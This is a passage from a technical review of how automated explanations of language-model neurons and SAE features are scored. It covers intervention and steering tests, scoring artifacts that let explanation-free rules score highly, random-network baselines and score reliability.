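Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons for both kinds of success. By their count, about 1,700 explanations, the top 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They randomly sampled 300 of these.

Their observational test treats an explanation $E$ as a set of strings, $[\![E]\!]$. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2003" but also "the year before 2002". It has no end, so in practice the test uses a finite sample. The explanation is correct if, for every test string $q$,

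$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

where $a(q)$ is the neuron's highest activation on the tokens of the string.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't see the letters inside a token. The researchers used a program to label those cases instead.

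Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contained information about their neurons. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, but choosing only the highest-scored explanations wouldn't have raised F1.

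Some of the errors follow a pattern. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed weekdays that didn't follow "on". Another, explained as "small or minor changes", was about as active on words for large changes. In at least six of 100 explanations with recall errors, the neuron was also active on the opposite of what the explanation described. More often, it was active on another coherent group of inputs unrelated to the explanation, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

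The test counts any activation above zero, which is strict because GPT-4 wrote the explanations from each neuron's strongest activations. A higher cut-off would probably improve recall but reduce precision.

### Swapping a neuron's value

The intervention test checks whether the neuron carries information that the model uses. For the explanation "years", it works as follows.

1. Choose a template whose correct continuation depends on the concept, such as "The year after Y is", and confirm that GPT-2 XL completes it correctly.
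2. Run the model on a source prompt, with 2000 as the year, and record the neuron's value $z$.
3. Run it on a base prompt, with 2023 as the year, but replace the neuron's value with $z$.
4. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

The swap succeeds if

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

where $M(s)$ is the model's run on the source prompt, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is its run on the base prompt with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the swap succeeds.

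Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital, and each task had 256 prompt pairs. About 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total, concern one of the six concepts.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They therefore ranked the neurons by their GPT-4 explanations and swapped larger and larger groups, from the top 1% to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped groups chosen at random and groups chosen by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts.

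Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, while later layers mattered only when the researchers swapped several consecutive ones together. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% of them, still about 1,280 neurons, produced 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using GPT-4's explanations to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

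The comparison somewhat favors the activation ranking, which used the test prompts themselves. The explanation ranking may also run out of neurons with relevant explanations. Only 0.3% of explanations mention time expressions, so most neurons in the "top 1%" for that concept probably have explanations about something else. Explanations did better than chance only for numbers, which 13% of them mention. For the rarer concepts, the explanations may therefore have done poorly because they missed most of the neurons involved, not because they were false. The success of the activation ranking also suggests that predictive and causal success often go together when the prediction is good enough.

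### Doubts about words and about neurons

Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is a good medium for explanations. One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether it includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and the similarly vague "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean Italian food or pizza toppings. In conversation, people would ask which was meant. A restricted form of English would be less ambiguous, but readers would need training to understand it, so Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language instead. That would suit a neuron that responds to "on" before a weekday, but it is much less promising for "college towns", where a list of included and excluded examples would probably clarify the phrase with less effort.

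They also doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain. In another experiment, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, to predict whether an explanation applied. The neurons were either those with the most similar explanations or random ones from the same layer.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
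| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Groups of neurons predict better than single neurons, but 16 random neurons do nearly as well as 16 chosen ones. The table therefore suggests that information about a concept is spread widely through a layer, and it gives little reason to think that explanations of single neurons are a good way to find that information.

### Describing a unit by the words it promotes

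GPT-4 wrote its explanations only from inputs, so they may have described what activates the neuron rather than how the neuron affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that promoted the concept of war when active. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

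They propose two ways of describing outputs. VocabProj takes the direction $v$ that the unit adds to a token's vector and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. GPT-4o-mini reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. This takes one matrix multiplication and no search through a corpus, but it ignores any effect that passes through later layers. TokenChange captures those effects by setting the unit to a high value on 32 random prompts and recording which tokens' scores change most.

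Gur-Arieh and colleagues evaluated descriptions in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the unit's average peak activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued short openings such as "I think" while the researchers held the unit at a fixed value. They did the same with two random units, and GPT-4o-mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

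The table shows the percentage of descriptions of SAE features that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test.

| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | GPT-2 Small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
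| All three kinds of data, one description | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three descriptions, joined together | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

Descriptions based on activating texts do much better on the input test. On the output test, VocabProj and TokenChange do only slightly better here, and sometimes no better, given margins of error of two to three points. The difference was clearer for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, where VocabProj descriptions passed 56.5% of the time and those based on activating texts passed 49.2%. The output test also favors TokenChange, because TokenChange amplifies the unit in much the same way as the test does.

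Combining the data produced the largest gains, surprisingly on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the unit. If so, part of the gain comes from using the peak activation, which a single word can raise.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested 2,560 raw MLP neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Descriptions from activating texts passed the input test for 85.6% of neurons, and those by Choi and colleagues passed for 89.8%. These rates are far higher than those for SAE features, but the comparison favors neurons because a feature that is zero on all ten sentences fails automatically, whereas a neuron nearly always has some difference in activation. Combined descriptions passed the output test for only about 42% of neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change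 the residual stream gradually, which could make their units harder to steer.

Descriptions from the vocabulary also can't capture effects that have no natural expression in words, such as those that depend on a token's position.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a graded score for the same purpose. They take prompts that end at the first token on which an SAE feature is active, raise the feature's activation from that token onwards, and let the model write up to eight more tokens. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads the text and gives a probability to the statement that it contains "an amplified amount of" whatever the explanation describes. The score is

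$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

where $z$ is the explanation, $i$ is text written with the intervention, $g$ is text written without it, and the average is over prompts. If the altered text typically makes the explanation ten times as probable, the score is about 2.3.

The explanations are also based on the feature's effects on the output. Another copy of Llama receives ten prompts, along with the tokens whose probability rose most, and summarises what the feature promotes.

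This approach works for some features that detection and fuzzing leave unexplained. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those places have no simple property in common. An explainer would have to reproduce much of the model's own prediction to describe those places, but it can describe the feature's effect in one word.

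Across features in that layer, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features with poor input explanations tended to have somewhat clearer effects on the output. Intervention scores were higher for real explanations than for shuffled ones, and higher for features of a trained SAE than for those of a random SAE. In early layers, though, they were low for almost every feature. Paulo and colleagues ran this experiment only on SAE features, so it is unknown whether intervention scoring would find clear effects for many raw neurons with poor input explanations.

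Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar pattern across the layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list, and its output score measures how probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse.

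A feature can have a low input score even when its inputs are easy to describe. The "trade war" unit, for example, could score zero because the words that activate it aren't the words it promotes.

The output score identified features useful for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a concept. On a standard steering benchmark, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases.

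### When other neurons share the work

A neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Suppose the model scores "2024" 5 points higher than "2001", and 100 neurons each carry a little information about the year. Swapping all of them puts "2024" 5 points behind, a change of 10 points, so each neuron accounts for 0.1 points. Swapping one neuron only reduces the lead to 4.9, and the answer stays the same. The success rate remains zero until the experimenter swaps more than half of the neurons.

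Huang and colleagues' failure to find an effective single neuron is therefore weak evidence against any particular explanation. A score that measures the change in the preference, as ADAG's output contributions are meant to, would detect the 0.1. But the sharing of work among neurons can't explain the group results. Groups chosen by activation had large effects, while groups of the same size chosen by explanation mostly didn't.

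*A Is for Absorption* and earlier work found that one concept may also be split among several SAE features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Features whose directions resemble a direction trained to detect the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so it makes sense to test them together as well as separately.

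### Interventions outside the normal range

Amplifying a unit too strongly can stop the model from writing normal text. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a feature that is active on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over. This is some evidence about the feature, since "school" often follows "primary", but it doesn't show that the feature normally makes the model write about schools. At lower strengths, amplifying the feature had no visible effect on the topic.

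Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to explain, because it forces the same output every time. Their remedy, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use, is to compare units at a fixed strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token probabilities:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

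where $p$ gives the normal probabilities after prompt $x$ and $p_I$ the altered ones. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the intervention changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used targets of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 1, their test gave similar results but the text degenerated, and one feature about buying things produced long runs of the word "purchase".

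Using a fixed divergence makes the comparison fairer, but a neuron with little influence may need an abnormally large activation to reach the target. Evaluators should therefore also report that activation next to the neuron's highest activation on ordinary text. Swapping in the neuron's value from another prompt largely avoids this problem, because the neuron does take that value on the other prompt. But when an experimenter swaps hundreds of neurons at once, the result may be a combination of old and new values that the model never produces.

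### One explanation or two

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23 others, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23 the two complemented each other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The two descriptions probably agree less often when either has failed a test, so a single phrase is likely to be enough for fewer than half of all features.

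Confusing what activates a neuron with what the neuron does to the output is a practical problem. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report a 38% failure rate for explanations from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and list misidentified output features among the causes. They built an agent that could run causal experiments and revise its explanations, but its results were only about as good as Delphi's.

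Explanations that make different causal claims also need different tests. A neuron for "years" might pass Huang and colleagues' swapping test because it carries the year to later layers, without making the model any more likely to mention years. A steering test would miss that role. Conversely, a neuron that promotes the word "year" might carry no information about which year it is. Oikarinen and colleagues restrict their framework to explanations of inputs, so their checks on scoring formulas don't cover swapping or steering tests.

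Output tests should also include the context in which the unit normally operates. Amplifying the "trade war" unit after "I think" shows whether it makes the model more likely to mention war in general, but not whether it does so in articles about tariffs. Paulo and colleagues' prompts are better here because each ends where the feature becomes active. But the prompts contain at most 64 tokens and the continuations at most eight, so the tests would miss an effect that depends on a much earlier passage or appears a paragraph later.

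## Checking that a score depends on the explanation

A score is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would score lower. The easiest check is to score each unit with an explanation written for a different unit, keeping the test items, the scorer and the formula the same. If the score barely falls, the scorer is getting its answers from something other than the explanation.

### Swapping explanations between units

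Chen tried this on 400 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, using the explanations GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's 2023 release. Three scorers answered the same question about every token, and the table gives their average simulation scores.

| Scorer | Neuron's own explanation | Another neuron's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.068 | 0.014 |

Llama scored only 0.068, but it did better with the right explanation than with a wrong one on 295 of the 400 neurons, so it was clearly using the text. Qwen scored slightly higher but still got two fifths of that score with wrong explanations, probably by predicting which words tend to activate neurons in general. The gap between the columns measures a scorer's use of the explanation better than the first column does.

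Wrong explanations can score above chance, as the best of five swapped-in explanations did in PRISM's random check. The control should therefore take the best of as many swapped-in explanations as real ones. A random swap is also an easy test to pass. Replacing "college towns" with "Python comments" will lower the score even if the scorer only recognizes the general topic, whereas replacing it with "state capitals" tests whether the details matter.

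Leaving the explanation blank is a less reliable check than swapping it for another. The version of Chen's small scorer trained on Neuronpedia's snippets without explanations, mentioned earlier, reached 83% of the full score, so the snippets alone contain much of the information needed. Yet the version trained with explanations kept only 12% of its score when the explanation was blank, probably because a blank explanation was unlike its training data.

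Swapping in a wrong explanation may not reveal that a scorer relies on hints in the test items. The scorer might use those hints only when the explanation seems plausible. Given a wrong explanation, it would answer "no" to everything and get a balanced accuracy of 0.5, as the evaluator hoped. Given the right one, it would use the hints and score well. The evaluator therefore has to look at how the items were made to find out whether they contain such hints.

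### Marks that give the answer away

Chen checked whether scores depend on the explanation by using explanation-free rules, which predict the answers from how the test items were built. The main test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 Small. It covered 1,001 runs, each containing one scorer's answers for one feature. A run typically has 20 snippets on which the feature is active and five on which it isn't, with some tokens marked in every snippet.

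In an active snippet, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that snippet. An inactive snippet has no activations, so the software marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens per active snippet, rounded up. This count mistakenly includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in active snippets. For example, if each active snippet has four active tokens but only two reach the 30% cut-off, each active snippet gets two marks and each inactive snippet gets four. In the stored runs, inactive snippets had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

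Chen's rule answers "no" if a snippet has exactly $n$ marks and "yes" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that were given the explanations averaged 0.838. The rule's only errors are on active snippets, roughly 6% of which happen to have $n$ marks.

The comparison favours the rule in one respect, because Chen gives it $n$, which the software calculates from the activations. A second rule, which doesn't use $n$, answers "yes" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, then fixed it before testing it on 500 more features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On Gemma 2 2B, with only 27 runs, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

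The language models received five snippets per request, so they couldn't have compared marks across a whole run. But they could have detected whether the marks in a snippet formed one unbroken stretch. A rule that answers "yes" whenever they do scored 0.913 on the additional features, although on Gemma it did worse than the language models.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction looks sound, because the software also shuffles the snippets, and rerunning it reproduced the stored order in all 2,030 runs Chen checked.

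Marks can also give away the answer by their position. The software resets its random number generator before marking inactive snippets, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which are rarely the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked scored 0.979. Delphi, EleutherAI's current software, always marks one particular position in an inactive 32-token passage, but only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items Chen built from Delphi's code. Such rules don't work on SAEBench because it uses detection, which has no marks.

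There is a simple limit on how well any rule that reads only the marks can do:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac12\left(1 + \max_A \left|P_+(A) - P_-(A)\right|\right)$$

Here $P_+(A)$ and $P_-(A)$ are the shares of active and inactive items whose marks belong to a set of patterns $A$. In the stored runs, all inactive snippets have $n$ marks and about 6% of active ones do, which allows a score of at least $\frac12(1 + 0.94) = 0.97$. If both kinds of item have the same distribution of marks, the limit is 0.5. An evaluator can arrange this by giving each inactive snippet the mark positions of an active one.

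These results are for SAE features. The count cue could be stronger for raw neurons, because if a neuron is weakly active on most tokens, $n$ would be close to the snippet's length even though few tokens would pass the 30% cut-off.

### Hints about where the activation is

Simulation doesn't mark any tokens, but the way evaluators cut passages can reveal where the feature activates. In the 500-feature sample, activation peaks on the central token, the ninth of 17, in 91.3% of Neuronpedia's active snippets. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

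It is easy to see why the figure is so high. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are central, and suppose all other tokens have zero activation. The correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the central activations divided by their mean. With 20 active snippets of equal strength and five inactive ones, $\pi$ is 1/17, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.89. Real features score lower because some neighbouring tokens are active and the peaks vary in strength. Jev, which did read the explanations, averaged only 0.478 on a similar set of stored snippets.

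OpenAI's test passages for GPT-2 XL don't have this problem, since the strongest activation can be anywhere. But they mix a neuron's top passages with random ones, so knowing which passage a token belongs to helps predict its activation. Chen tested a predictor that gives every token in a passage that passage's true average activation. It scored 0.288 on the 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

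This predictor uses the true passage averages, so no explanation-free rule could quite match it. Its score is the upper limit for any prediction that treats all tokens in a passage alike. A rule that doesn't use those averages still gets most of that score. OpenAI's files list the five top passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227, better than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw that order, so this isn't evidence that it used the same shortcut. But a score of 0.160 alone doesn't show any ability to find the right token in a passage.

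### Splitting a correlation in two

A pooled correlation gives credit both for identifying the right passages and for identifying the right tokens within them. Chen separates the two as follows:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. $\eta^2$ is the share of the true activations' total variance that lies between passage averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term is the within-passage part and the second is the between-passage part.

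For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "Auburn" and 0 on every other token in the passages "She moved to Auburn" and "He cooked some rice", with one token per word. Its average activation is 2 in the first passage and 0 in the second. One seventh of the variance is between passages, so $\eta = 0.38$.

| Prediction for the two passages | Within part | Between part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
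| (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 8) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The third prediction identifies the passage without picking out a word, yet it scores 0.38. The fourth identifies the same passage but picks out the wrong word, and it scores below zero. A simulator that is uncertain about the token scores higher by spreading its prediction over the whole passage.

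In one of Chen's own comparisons, Jev scored 0.197 on the GPT-2 XL neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About three quarters of that lead came from the between-passage part. Jev had no lead in rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations.

An explanation that correctly names the topic of a neuron's top passages should get some credit for identifying the right passages. For a neuron active throughout French text, that is most of what there is to explain. Predicting where the neuron activates within a passage matters more when the explanation names a word or phrase.

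### What happens without the hints

A hint can exist without the scorer using it. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items for the 500 features so that each inactive snippet had the mark positions of an active one. The count rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499, about the level of guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that produced the stored scores, fell by only 0.001 from its original 0.861, so its answers evidently didn't depend on the hint in the marks.

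The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, is less reassuring. Gemini accepted active snippets with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other active snippets from the same run, while Llama's rate differed by only 4 points, within the margin of error. Gemini may have learned to rely on a mark in the middle, or those snippets may have been harder to judge. Chen couldn't rescore the items with Gemini because Google had already retired it. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored slightly higher once the hints were removed.

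Chen also built simulation items without the centre hint. These were 64-token windows cut at random positions around the activations of 49 GPT-2 Small features, plus random windows. Predicting the centre token now scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with another feature's, and did better with the right one for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted in OpenAI's original way, also scored higher with the right explanation (0.194) than with another feature's (0.019). The method can therefore work, at least for these features.

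Chen didn't show that any published ranking is wrong. Jev ranked the features similarly on the stored snippets and the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen also compared two SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B. The larger SAE's published fuzzing score was 0.03 higher, and removing the mark hints changed that gap by only 0.004.

Neither result is strong evidence that rankings are safe. When Chen planted a centre hint, the scores rose but the features stayed in nearly the same order, so we don't know whether the test would have detected a real reordering. In the comparison of SAEs, Llama's scores put the smaller SAE slightly ahead even before Chen changed the marks, so the rescoring didn't reproduce the lead it was supposed to check.

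### Models that never learned anything

An explanation can pass all these checks and still describe something that has little to do with what the model learned. To test for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

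- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model)
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. They found many features active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and couldn't make sense of the rest.

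A random network can produce such features because it treats every occurrence of a token in much the same way. "Trainers" always enters as the same vector, and the random weights transform that vector consistently, so an SAE can find a direction that identifies the word. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues also give a more general argument. If an input is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change but $z$ does not, so an SAE can still find sparse structure.

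To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, they used the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its most activating texts. A feature active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed low, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations.

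### Features that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder decides when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of restriction:

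- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder can change.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and then judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages per feature. The fully trained SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90. The paper gives the soft-frozen SAE's average as 0.87 in one place and 0.88 in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

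The soft-frozen baseline is much less random than it sounds. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Let $u$ be a feature's starting direction and $t$ a useful direction at right angles to it. The SAE may move the feature to $0.8u + 0.6t$, which has a similarity of 0.8 to $u$ and 0.6 to $t$. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction will almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given target, but training can still move the feature a long way towards that target.

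More importantly, a fuzzing or detection score depends on when a feature is active, and in both decoder baselines the encoder can learn this from the trained model's activations. The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant baseline for explanations of inputs. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Even that is more than one might expect from random projections, so a single well-explained feature isn't impressive on its own.

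The gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs comes from one run each. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE repeatedly with SAEBench's similar test and put the smallest reliable difference at 0.016. If that figure applies here, the trained SAE's advantage is real but small.

For raw neurons, the equivalent baseline is a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. Bau and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind by rotating an image network's representation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made the comparison in a language model and found that the individual coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to explain than random directions. SAE features scored higher than these baselines even when all the test texts were random, though every method scored lower on random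 texts alone than on a mixture of top and random texts.

### Is the score at fault?

After Heap and colleagues' paper appeared, commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* disagreed about what had gone wrong. One view was that the evaluation method was at fault, because features from a random network would surely look much worse on inspection. Another was that random networks still have single-token features, and "active on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and score.

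The second view fits the evidence better. If any explanation could get a high score, the control would have scored high too, and it didn't. When a feature in an untrained network is active on "trainers", an explanation naming that word is correct. But its score isn't evidence that the model learned the concept during training. Heap and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't mean SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features.

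Some of their examples do suggest a problem with the explanations. One feature of a random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation was about people or entities with authority over something. Another was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but its explanation was little more than "nouns or adjectives in various contexts". If explanations like these score well, the score is flawed after all. Swapping explanations among the random network's features would show whether they score well.

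Korznikov and colleagues' results need a different interpretation because the features in their decoder baselines still learn from a trained model when to be active. Many of these features therefore probably respond to structure that the model learned. Good scores for those features are no reason to distrust the score, but they show that it hardly depends on the decoder.

Single-token features are a particular problem for text because the same token recurs exactly. Photographs of airplanes all differ, so a random image network can't recognise an airplane as easily.

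### Which controls to run and report

The controls needed depend on the claim.

| Control | How to run it | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped explanations | Same items and scorer, and as many attempts as the real explanations had | The explanation's content isn't producing the score |
| Explanation-free rules | Predict the answers from the number of marks, their position and the order of the items | The items give the answers away |
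| Token lookup table | Predict each token's average activation from other texts | The explanation may add nothing beyond a list of words |
| Random directions, or an SAE with a frozen encoder | Explain and score them in the same way | The chosen units aren't special |
| Random-weight model | Train a new SAE if the units are SAE features | The score isn't evidence of anything learned |

Every evaluation should include the first two controls. Under Chen's standard, the score with the right explanation must exceed that of the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and the score with a swapped explanation must not exceed it. The evaluator should choose the rules before seeing the results, because trying enough of them will eventually turn up one that does well by luck.

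It is better to remove hints that let a scorer do well without the explanation than to report them. Evaluators can do this by cutting text windows at random positions, keeping the start-of-text token, and giving inactive examples the same distribution of marked tokens as active ones. Mixing top-activating and random passages always leaves some hints, so simulation scores should be reported with the within-passage part beside the total.

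The lookup table goes back to Bills and colleagues, and Atkinson and Feucht describe it as a list of the neuron's average activation on each token. It is a demanding baseline because it uses the neuron's own activations, so an explanation that scores lower isn't necessarily wrong. But comparing scores with it would immediately expose a "trainers" feature, and an explanation that is supposed to depend on context should at least score higher than the table.

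The last two controls matter when someone claims that particular units are worth explaining or that a model has learned a concept. Without them, a score slightly above 0.5 is hard to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports detection-style scores for a model in which only a few neurons are active at a time and for ordinary dense models, with random guessing as the baseline. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, far above any plausible baseline. The smallest dense model's neurons scored 0.565 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.61). In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, features of an SAE with random weights scored 0.54, so the dense neurons might be no easier to explain than random features.

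A low score may mean that the unit is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, measure how interpretable a feature is without asking for an explanation. If a feature does well on such a measure but its explanation scores badly, the next step is to try a better explainer.

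## Checking that a score repeats and agrees with people

A score can depend on the explanation and still come out differently the next time someone runs the evaluation. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much, using SAE features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with eight billion parameters. They scored explanations of up to about 250 features at a time by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (FADE's measure of whether strong activations occur only on the concept). Then they changed one part of the procedure and left the rest alone:

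- corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or program code from GitHub
- random draw: five sets of ten texts from the feature's 100 most activating ones, with a new explanation for each set
- explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, given the same ten texts
- wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

### The intraclass correlation

To summarise the results, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

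$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

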